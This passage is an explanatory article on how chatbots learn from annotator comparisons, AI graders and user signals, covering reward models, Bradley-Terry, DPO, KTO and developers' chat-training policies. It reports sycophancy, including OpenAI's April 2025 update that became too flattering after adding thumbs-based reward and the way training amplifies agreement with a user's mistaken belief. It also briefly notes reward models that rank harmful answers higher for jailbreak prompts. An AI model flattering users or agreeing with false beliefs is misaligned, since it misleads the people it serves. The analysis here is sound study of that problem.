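# How chatbots learn from preference data and proxy signals instead of direct user ratings

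## How chatbots are trained and what signals are available

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Its developer has trained it further to answer people instead of just continuing whatever they typed. This further training needs some measure of which answers are good, but nobody can measure usefulness directly, because it depends on what the person wanted and what happened after the conversation. Developers therefore train on proxy signals, which are measurable and, they hope, rise and fall with usefulness.

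The method that turned language models into chatbots relied mainly on paid annotators rather than user ratings. The annotators followed written instructions and compared several answers to the same prompt. Developers have since added judgments by other AI models. They also collect clicks on the thumb buttons under each answer, and can draw on evidence from users' ordinary conversations. How well each of these signals tracks usefulness has to be assessed separately.

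### One prompt through three stages

Suppose a user asks a model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old.

Training begins with pretraining. The developer adjusts the network until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information, but it continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Fortune (2022) illustrated the problem with OpenAI's GPT-3, which might well respond to a request about the moon landing by writing more requests of the same kind. On a web page, such a request could easily appear in a list of similar ones, and *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) explains that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word of internet text, not to do what the user wanted. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert,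 2025) gives another example. A large base model, asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the numbering of the Gregorian calendar.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning. People (or now, often, other models) write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer continues the next-token training on those examples. The model is scored only on how well it predicts the answers, not the prompts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. After this stage, a model will respond to the moon-landing request with an explanation.

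Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that training a model to imitate examples does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as using a different synonym from the one in the example. It pushes the model towards one particular text and provides no information about which other texts would have been just as good.

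Reinforcement learning addresses this by training on whole answers that the model has written. For example, the fine-tuned model might write several explanations of the moon landing, including one that focuses on orbital mechanics and one that starts with people flying to the moon in a very big rocket. An annotator then ranks them. The InstructGPT annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs in which one answer was marked as better than the other. The team used the rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which is higher for answers that annotators would probably prefer.

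Next, the chatbot writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts at this stage, none of which had human labels. If the reward model scores the answer about a big rocket above the one about orbital mechanics, the chatbot shifts towards answers like the first. A KL penalty, which grows as the chatbot's answers move away from those of the supervised model, limits this shift.

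Annotators preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. InstructGPT's additional training took less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining, which is why OpenAI described it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

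### Who judges, and in what form

Discussions of "human feedback" often conflate who judges an answer with what form the judgment takes. The judge may be an annotator, a user, or an AI grader, which is a language model that judges answers in a person's place. The judgment may be a direct rating (a score or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down given to one answer on its own), a preference comparison (a verdict that one answer to a prompt is better than another), a written correction, or something the user does next.

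Who gives feedback and what form it takes are separate questions. InstructGPT's annotators ranked answers, but they also scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7. ChatGPT has at times shown ordinary users two answers and asked them to pick one, so comparisons don't come only from annotators, and user feedback isn't limited to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. AI graders can compare answers too, or check a single answer against a list of criteria.

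The choice of judge matters because different judges know different things. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who passed a screening test and received detailed instructions. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to infer what those customers wanted, and they skipped any prompt that was too unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor's interpretation could differ from what the customer meant. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model learned the preferences of this group as they followed OpenAI's instructions.

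Lambert estimates that one human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says, human data is noisy but has little systematic bias, while AI data is consistent but biased, so a grader's quirks recur throughout the dataset. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) reports one such quirk. Models revised answers with and without access to a user's feedback, on artificial tasks with a known right answer and on more natural ones. Revisions that used the feedback fixed the problem significantly more often. But when a fix depended on the feedback alone, AI graders often failed to recognise it and chose the worse revision.

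Users have the advantage of knowing what they wanted, but they follow no rating instructions. They are also often poor judges of factual accuracy, since many of them asked because they did not know the answer.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates critiques, which concern a single piece of behaviour, from comparisons, which are relative and need at least two. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also distinguishes explicit from implicit feedback, and counts a correction as relative because it refers to an existing answer. Ratings convert easily into comparisons. The team behind UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI judgments, paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a lower-scoring one. Comparisons can't be converted back into ratings, because A can beat B even when both are wrong. Lambert stresses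 that the chosen answer in a preference dataset is often only the better of those available.

Implicit feedback is evidence about an answer's quality that developers infer from what the user does or says next. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks whether water is wet and demands a YES or a NO. The assistant replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that the answer was to be YES or NO only. Developers can tell from this objection what was wrong and how to fix it, even though the user gave no rating. Other replies are much less informative. In a conversation from *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), a user asks for some prompts for designing phone wallpaper, gets them, and sends the same request again with the word "Best" added. The user was disappointed, but the message doesn't show why.

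### What a deployed chatbot can record

| Signal | What it records | One way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A user's verdict on one answer | A pleasing answer may earn a thumbs-up that a correct but unwelcome one would not |
| Emoji reactions | The feeling that a user chose to attach to a message | A laughing face can greet a good joke or a ridiculous mistake |
| Side-by-side choices | Which of two answers the user picked | Both may be wrong, or so alike that the pick is close to random |
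| Retries | A repeated request, or a click for a new answer | The user may want another version of something they liked |
| Follow-up messages | The user's next request, complaint or thanks | The message may move the task along and imply nothing about the last answer |
| Copied or accepted text | That the user took the text away or kept it | People copy text they have not checked, and text they mean to rewrite |
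| Conversation length | The number of messages or minutes | A long exchange may mean interest, or repeated failure to get an answer |
| Return visits | Whether the user comes back after a given time | Habit or lack of an alternative can bring people back |

Thumbs, reactions and side-by-side choices require a deliberate act from the user. The other signals arise from ordinary use, so there are far more of them, but interpreting them takes guesswork. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which works with follow-up messages, states the assumption that such methods need, which is that users who step in to change an answer are on average trying to get a next answer that satisfies them more. It also lists the exceptions: the model may misinterpret the message, the message may advance the task instead of revising the answer, and the user's goals may change halfway. Even sorting the messages is hard. In one example,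 a user who had received two batches of ideas for summer-camp themes asked for 20 more. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* classes that message as a retry, though a satisfied user might well have typed the same thing.

Unlike a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which rates one answer, a return visit reflects a person's whole experience of the product and cannot be traced to a particular answer. Developers can still use such measures to choose between versions of a chatbot by running an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions and compares the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the measures in the company's tests.

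### Why direct ratings are not enough

Few users rate chatbot responses directly. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied Cider Chat, a chat assistant for programmers with thumb buttons on every response. Users rated about 200 turns, or 0.6% of the total, spread over 2% of conversations. Satisfaction could be inferred from the tone of the user's next message in about 67% of conversations, which were all those where the user wrote more than one message. That figure somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because strong feeling was rare. About 0.2% of turns were extremely negative and 0.03% extremely positive. Users of a public chatbot may also click the thumb buttons at a different rate than programmers using a work tool.

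The answers that users rate are not a random sample, which is a bigger problem than the sample's small size. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), people leave feedback when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks, so an answer's chance of being rated depends on its quality, which is what the developer wants to estimate. The paper cites a deployed system in which the raw feedback implied that 34% of answers were good, while the corrected figure was 83%. If every rating were accurate, a gap that size would mean that a bad answer was between nine and ten times as likely as a good one to be rated. This is one deployment, reported second-hand, and the ratio elsewhere could be quite different, but developers cannot work it out from the ratings alone.

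People also use scales differently. Two annotators may agree on which of two answers is better, but one scores them 5 and 4 out of 5 while the other, a harsher marker, scores them 3 and 2. If the scores are pooled, the worse answer's 4 from the lenient annotator is higher than the better answer's 3 from the harsh one. Asking both annotators which answer they prefer avoids this problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) chose comparisons mainly for a related reason, which was that they found people could compare consistently much more easily than they could score consistently. This finding reflects one team's experience with video clips of simulated tasks, and they did not measure how much scales differ from person to person.

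Asking users for ratings can disrupt the conversation, so Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) turned to implicit feedback in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings still have some use, but they are a poor training signal on their own. Some training algorithms accept single up or down marks without paired responses, and OpenAI reports that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

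### From simulated robots to chatbots

Learning from comparisons is older than chatbots. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from simulated robotics tasks and Atari games, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model to the choices and used it to train the system, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. With 700 comparisons, the robotics systems nearly matched others trained on the true score, and 900 comparisons, less than an hour's work, were enough to train a simulated robot to do backflips. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts in 2020. People preferred the summaries of a model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated examples. Some of the gain came from length, since the trained models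 wrote longer summaries, and allowing for this cut their lead over the human-written ones by about five percentage points. InstructGPT extended the method in 2022 from one task to whatever customers typed, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that the techniques came from control problems, where success has a clear definition, and that conversation lacks such a definition.

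Annotators' comparisons are now one signal among several. Lambert calls reinforcement learning from human feedback "just one piece of post-training", the name for everything that follows pretraining. Much of the recent growth in post-training has come from tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer without using anyone's preferences. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it scores answers on a weighted set of signals, but it did not give the weights. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

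## What developers say they train on

OpenAI listed its weighted signals in a May 2025 post about how it updates the models behind ChatGPT. Each update involves a new round of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Staff often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one candidate model. OpenAI said it was always trying out new signals and that each "has its quirks".

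User ratings can enter this process through the reward and through the decision to release a model. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to what it called its primary reward signal, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. Ratings are also among the measures in the A/B tests that OpenAI considers when deciding whether to release a candidate model, so clicks can influence which model people get even if nobody trains on them.

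Readers can learn little from a list of training signals without the weights, because two developers could truthfully publish the same list and still reward different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer scores answers from 0 to 1 on correctness and on how much users like them, then adds up the weighted scores. A blunt, accurate answer gets 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for liking, while a flattering, less accurate one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness carries 80% of the weight and liking 20%, the blunt answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.66. If liking carries more than 37.5%, the flattering answer scores higher.

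### Which companies train on chats

Whether a company can use a person's chats and clicks in any of these stages depends on its terms. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms for personal accounts let them train on conversations unless the user opts out. Even then, they can train on conversations the user has rated.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford team read 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and coded them by hand. They concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default, but this rests partly on inference. Amazon's written policies don't cover this, so the team relied on a notice in its chatbot's interface, and their table marks Amazon as "Not Specified". Google and Meta write only that they could use chats, and the team assumes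 that companies do whatever they have not expressly ruled out. That assumption is sensible for someone deciding what to type into a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence of what goes into a model.

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, was not in the study. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models, xAI automatically opted in all users of the social network X to sharing their data for AI training.

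The table below gives the terms for personal accounts. The entries for OpenAI come from its *Data controls in ChatGPT* and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, both as of November 2026. The entries for Anthropic come from its *Is my data used for model training?* and *How long do you store my data?*. The entries for Google and Meta come from King and colleagues and may be out of date.

| Developer | Default | Way to opt out | How long it keeps chats |
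|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training on for Free, Plus and Pro plans | A setting | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Anthropic | User chooses at sign-up; the policy permits training unless the user opts out | A setting | Up to 5 years, de-identified, with training on; a 30-day period with it off |
| Google | Training on for adults | Yes, but the policies do not make it clear | 18 months, or 3 or 36 if the user prefers; 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
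| Meta | Training on | None specified | As long as Meta considers necessary |

These defaults apply to consumers. For businesses the default is reversed, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on their data unless they agree. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers can now also keep prompts and responses on their own servers. King and colleagues object that companies get better privacy than the public. The different defaults also mean that training data will over-represent conversations from personal accounts and mostly lack those from company accounts.

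### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic was the last of the six to train on chats by default. An earlier version of its *Privacy Policy* ruled out training on a conversation unless the safety team's systems had flagged it or the user had reported it or opted in. In August 2025 the company announced new terms in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October (originally 28 September) to choose a setting. After that, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

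Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, while *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Users did have to make a selection, but the policy permits training "unless you opt out through your account settings", according to the text reproduced by the tracking site ConductAtlas in *Anthropic Privacy Policy*.

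The default matters because most people leave settings alone. An opt-in system collects conversations only from volunteers, who may differ from other users. An opt-out system also includes everyone who never changed the setting, so it collects more data, and that data is probably closer to ordinary use. Anthropic's change may therefore give it a more representative sample for learning what people find useful. King and colleagues see opt-out collection as a failure of consent, since users are unlikely to understand what they are agreeing to. They say OpenAI's label for its setting, "Improve the model for everyone", uses guilt to discourage people from switching it off.

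Later revisions have kept the training choice. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, a running log, lists changes in January and July 2026 covering health data, connected apps, identity checks and research studies. The July entry repeats that users control whether their conversations are used to improve the company's models. ConductAtlas, in a *Change record* (2026), noted another edit in September 2026 that added 11 sentences, so anyone relying on these terms may want to check the current version.

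### What opting out covers

In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations after a user opts out. Anthropic promises to leave both old and new chats out of future training once a user opts out, but data it has already used stays in training runs that are under way and in models it has already trained.

Even when a user has opted out of training, Anthropic may use chats that its safety systems flag, including to train the models that its safeguards team uses to detect abuse. It keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. OpenAI may train on sessions in its Daybreak programme, which supports more sensitive work, even when the user has switched training off. Codex, its programming tool, has a separate setting for whether OpenAI can train on additional context from a user's coding environments, and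 ChatGPT's main training switch does not affect it.

Users can keep a single conversation out of training by using a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude. OpenAI may still keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

Both companies say they remove deleted chats from their systems within 30 days, but both keep data longer when the law requires it, and OpenAI exempts chats that it has already separated from the account and removed identifying details from. In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI sets no fixed limit for information that has entered its training data, which it keeps for as long as "reasonably necessary".

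### What a thumb click sends

When a user rates one answer with a thumb button, both OpenAI and Anthropic receive the entire conversation. OpenAI states that it may train on that conversation even if the user has opted out. Anthropic stores it for up to five years and may also train on it. In July 2024, Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data* listed the storage period as ten years.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* page for business customers says that the company excludes business data from training by default, but may train on chats that people report through the thumb buttons.

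King and colleagues found that Anthropic and Google explicitly listed user feedback as a source of training data, while the OpenAI documents they read did not specify it. OpenAI's current help pages confirm that it trains on feedback too. The company also uses cases that users flagged for testing. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how the model performs on them as part of its testing for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

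These rules skew the data. Users who leave training on contribute both rated and unrated conversations, while users who opt out contribute almost nothing except the conversations they rate, which may not be typical of the rest. A developer who pooled the two groups without correcting for this could misjudge the quality of the answers that opted-out users receive, and could not tell from the ratings alone whether the estimate was too low or too high.

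Privacy protections also limit what developers can learn from a rating. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. If someone gives a thumbs-up to a plan for repairing a leaking tap, then starts a new chat two days later because the kitchen has flooded, Anthropic would not connect the new chat to the rating, and the rating would stay positive. The safeguard is good for users, but it removes one of the few ways to check whether an answer that pleased someone turned out to be useful.

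### What "training" can mean

A developer with permission to train on a chat may use only the user's question, without learning whether the user liked the answers. It can have the model write several new answers and ask annotators or AI graders to judge them, as OpenAI did with its customers' prompts for InstructGPT. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice*, since replaced, described a similar process, in which human reviewers evaluated multiple responses to a prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

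A developer could also train the model to imitate the better conversations, or treat the user's follow-up messages as implicit feedback. Phrases such as "improve our models" cover all of these. OpenAI lists three main sources of training information and groups what users provide with what its human trainers and researchers provide. Readers can learn from these policies that a conversation might contribute to a model, but not whether the user's reaction to an answer would be used in training.

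### Written statements of aim

Developers have also published documents that describe how their chatbots should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In its May 2025 post, OpenAI said that it considers agreement with the Model Spec, among other things, when choosing reward signals, and that the staff who try out new models before release have internalised it. Such a document can therefore affect training by giving graders and testers a standard to apply even when users would prefer something else.

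The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. It tells the model to help users instead of flattering them or always agreeing, and to give honest criticism when someone asks for feedback on their work. An October 2025 revision added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot.

Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. The company uses it at several stages of training, including to have Claude produce training examples and rank possible answers. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to people's long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes, and to avoid flattery and attempts to foster excessive engagement. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude because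 it adds something to their lives, as a trusted friend does, and not out of compulsion.

A company that takes that last aim seriously cannot measure success by return visits alone, because a compulsive user and a well-served one may come back equally often. The constitution distinguishes between the two but does not include a way to measure the difference.

### Where text and practice can differ

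Laboratory experiments can test whether training on written principles changes a model's behaviour, but the principles alone don't show how much they influence a model when they conflict with another signal. OpenAI conceded in 2025 that it needed strong tests as well as stated goals. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update, but none of its pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

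Privacy policies have a different weakness as evidence because they mostly set out what a company may do. A company that trains on every eligible chat could publish the same policy as one that trains on very few. Outsiders such as Open Terms Archive and ConductAtlas can detect changes in the wording, but not in the training data.

Most of what outsiders know about practice comes from people who have done the work. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contractors reviewing chat transcripts for Meta. The contractors said they routinely had access to information that identified users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they were shown. These accounts show that people read some of Meta's chats, but not what effect the contractors' judgments had on the model.

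## How comparisons become a reward score

A preference comparison records only which answer an annotator preferred, but reinforcement learning requires a score for every answer the chatbot might write. Developers usually convert comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. Its assumptions determine how much of the annotators' judgment the chatbot learns.

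Suppose a user believes that people use only 10% of their brains and asks what the other 90% is for. One answer goes along with the belief and another corrects it. In 100 comparisons, annotators choose the agreeing answer 55 times, which is only a slight preference.

### From wins to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the difference between two scores fixes the probability that one answer beats the other:

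P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. An answer whose score is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose score is higher by 2 wins 88%. This lead in score equals the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. The agreeing answer's odds are 55 to 45, so its lead is log(55/45), or about 0.20.

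A reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so developers fit a neural network instead of working out each lead by hand. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual method. The network scores both answers in each comparison, and the training algorithm adjusts it to reduce this loss:

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss is small when the network scores the winner well above the loser and large when it does the opposite. If the network scores the two brain answers equally, the average loss over the 100 comparisons is 0.693. The average reaches its minimum of 0.688 when the agreeing answer leads by 0.20, which makes the predicted win rate match the real one. With a lead of 2, the average rises to 1.027, because the loss is 2.13 on each of the 45 comparisons that the correcting answer won.

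The formula assumes that a single number per answer can account for everyone's choices. Developers can test this assumption. If the correcting answer in turn beats a third answer by 55 to 45, the leads add up to 0.40, and the model must predict that the agreeing answer beats the third one 60% of the time. The model also cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Lambert and colleagues trace the underlying idea, that any preference can be measured on a scale, through several centuries of philosophy and economics, and note that some economists still reject it. They add that people's preferences change over time, whereas a reward is supposed to stay fixed.

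### A score means nothing on its own

If the agreeing answer scores 0.20 and the correcting answer 0, the model predicts a 55% win rate for the agreeing answer. It predicts the same rate if they score 100.20 and 100. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the chatbot that training should produce. Developers often shift the scores to average zero by convention.

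A high score does not show that an answer is good, and scores for different prompts aren't comparable. An answer that beat a terrible alternative may score higher than an excellent answer that narrowly beat a similarly good one on another prompt.

A developer with direct ratings can instead fit a model by least-squares regression, which minimises the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. With enough data, the prediction for each answer approaches its average rating. A prediction of 6 out of 7 then means that people rated the answer highly, whatever the alternatives were.

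The two methods can disagree about which answer is better. Suppose the 55 annotators who chose the agreeing answer would have rated it 6 and the correcting answer 5, while the other 45 would have rated the agreeing answer 2 and the correcting answer 7. The average ratings are 4.2 for agreeing and 5.9 for correcting, so regression gives the correcting answer a higher score. The agreeing answer still wins the comparisons 55 to 45, because a mild preference and a strong one each count as one win.

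Regression works better here only if a point on the rating scale means the same thing to every rater. Comparisons don't require this, but they discard how strongly raters prefer one response to another, along with differences in how raters use the scale.

### From a slight preference to a habit

After fitting the reward model, the developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores without straying too far from where it started. In symbols, training maximises

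average r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y is an answer, π is the set of probabilities with which the chatbot gives each possible answer, and π_ref is the same for the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained chatbot's answers, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the chatbot favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. The number β sets the price of drifting, so a small β allows more change.

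This problem has an exact solution. The quantity to maximise is the average of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Since r(y) is the same as β log e^(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into

−β log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β))]

The product in the denominator does not add up to 1 over all answers, but dividing it by its total, Z, gives a proper set of probabilities:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective now equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. Ideal training therefore multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by e^(r/β).

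For two answers, Z cancels, so the odds of the agreeing answer become its starting odds multiplied by e^(0.20/β), or (55/45)^(1/β). Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time. The table uses four values of β that Rafailov and colleagues tried in one experiment.

| β | Odds of agreeing after training | Share of agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
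| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 to 1 | 98% |

At β = 1, the chatbot reproduces the annotators' split. At 0.1 and 0.05, it turns a slight preference into a nearly constant one, even though the reward model has estimated the annotators' preference perfectly. The objective favors giving the higher-scoring answer as often as the penalty allows, and it has no term for matching the proportions in which people chose. At β = 0.1, giving that answer 88% of the time raises the average score by 0.077 and incurs a penalty of 0.033. Giving it every time would raise the score by 0.100 but incur a penalty of 0.069, leaving a smaller net gain.

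The result also depends on the starting model. If it agrees with the mistaken user only 1% of the time, the same training at β = 0.1 raises that to 7%. These numbers describe the ideal solution, which real training only approximates. The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling both β and every score produces the same chatbot.

### Training without a separate reward model

Developers usually train a reward model, then have it score large numbers of answers that the chatbot writes. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips both steps.

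They started from the exact solution and rearranged it to express the score in terms of the chatbot:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

This looks useless at first, because Z is a total over every possible answer and is too expensive to estimate. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out. Putting the rearranged score into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the chatbot itself:

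−log σ(β log[π(winner)/π_ref(winner)] − β log[π(loser)/π_ref(loser)])

The developer can minimise this loss directly on the stored comparisons, so DPO needs less computation. Each step makes the winning answer more likely and the losing answer less likely, with larger adjustments for pairs that the chatbot ranks the wrong way round. With equal starting probabilities, the loss on the 100 brain comparisons is lowest when σ(β log[π(agreeing)/π(correcting)]) equals 0.55. This gives odds of (55/45)^(1/β), as before, so DPO amplifies a slight preference just as much.

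*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists simpler implementation and more stable training among DPO's benefits. In the original tests, which used models with up to 6 billion parameters, people preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time over those from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

DPO is equivalent to the usual method if the starting model gives every answer some probability and the network is flexible enough to reach the ideal solution. This is true even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, but both methods fit that model, so a poor fit can cause the same errors in DPO. DPO learns only from answers that someone has already compared, whereas reinforcement learning scores the chatbot's new answers during training and can use prompts that have no comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did better than PPO on news articles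 after training on Reddit posts, but they called for more thorough study of how well it works on unfamiliar material.

### Learning from single good or bad labels

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, with no second answer to compare it to. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a loss for such data in *KTO*. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

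KTO measures how far training has raised an answer's probability, s = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and compares this with a reference point z, the chatbot's KL divergence from the starting model. An answer labelled good contributes σ(β(s − z)), an answer labelled bad contributes σ(β(z − s)), and training raises the total. Raising a good answer's probability doesn't increase its value if z rises just as much, so the chatbot has to learn what makes that answer good. The developer can give one label more weight if it is much rarer than the other.

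Because σ levels off at both ends, answers with a very high or very low s have little influence. This helps when s is extreme because someone clicked the wrong button, but it may also limit learning from difficult answers that are correctly labelled. To use ratings, a developer can count those above a threshold as good and the rest as bad, and give extreme ratings more weight.

KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. However, most of its labels came from comparisons that the researchers had split up, labeling each winner good and each loser bad. In one test, they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%, and KTO still beat DPO. This suggests that pairs are not essential, but it doesn't show that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would work as well, since users choose which answers to rate.

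KTO also treats disagreement differently. Splitting the 100 brain comparisons into 200 labels gives the agreeing answer 55 good labels and 45 bad ones, and the correcting answer 45 good and 55 bad. With equal weights, the good and bad labels on each answer partly cancel out, leaving a small net push towards agreeing. That push continues whatever the current balance between the two answers, so the loss has no minimum at 55% or 88%. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO resolves contradictory preferences in favour of the majority, and that this conflicts with many theories of fairness.

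They see a different fault in DPO, which can leave the minority's choice as the more likely answer. In the brain example at β = 0.1, this happens if the starting model gives the agreeing answer less than about 12% of the time, because multiplying its odds by 7.4 is not enough to overtake the correcting answer. They consider KTO's worst case better. But if the majority has chosen the less accurate answer, DPO's tendency to stay close to the starting model is a safeguard.

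### Strong feelings and narrow majorities

A 55–45 split can arise in different ways. Every annotator might lean slightly towards the agreeing answer and choose it 55 times out of 100, or 55 annotators might always choose it while the other 45 never would. The reward model gets the same data in both cases and assigns the same lead of 0.20.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a judgment but isn't given to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or mood. They prove that, with hidden context, a reward model trained with the standard loss ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average win rate against all the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model flexible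 enough to give each answer any score.

Under this rule, a third answer can change the order of the first two. Suppose annotators also see a vague answer that avoids the question. The agreeing answer beats it 60% of the time, and the correcting answer beats it 90% of the time. The agreeing answer now has an average win rate of 57.5% and the correcting answer 67.5%, so the reward model ranks the correcting answer first, even though it loses to the agreeing answer 55% to 45% when the two are compared directly. The ranking therefore depends partly on which answers the developer included. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, because someone who wants one answer to win can mark down its main rival in every comparison.

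Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. For the low-income minority, the information may decide whether they can afford college. Suppose, with invented values, that mentioning the grants makes an answer 1 unit less useful to 80% of users and 20 units more useful to the other 20%. The mention adds 3.2 units on average, but answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to mention the grants or omit them, then after ideal training at β = 0.1 it would mention them in about one in a million answers.

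The ranking does match average usefulness if people's deviations from the average follow the same pattern for every answer and are independent between answers. Random noise in each judgment might roughly meet these conditions, but the grants do not, because people are far more sharply divided over them than over most advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that without some such condition, no deterministic method can always recover the order of average usefulness from comparisons alone, however many it has.

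Developers should not necessarily give strong preferences more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Counting each win equally at least stops a few annotators from deciding the result by claiming to have very strong preferences.

They propose having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. They tested this on Anthropic data in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets scored the harmful response higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into unsafe behaviour. Ranking answers by the low end of the predicted range cut this to 20% in one version and 13% in another. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. They tested only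 the reward models' rankings and did not train chatbots on them.

### How much usefulness can go missing

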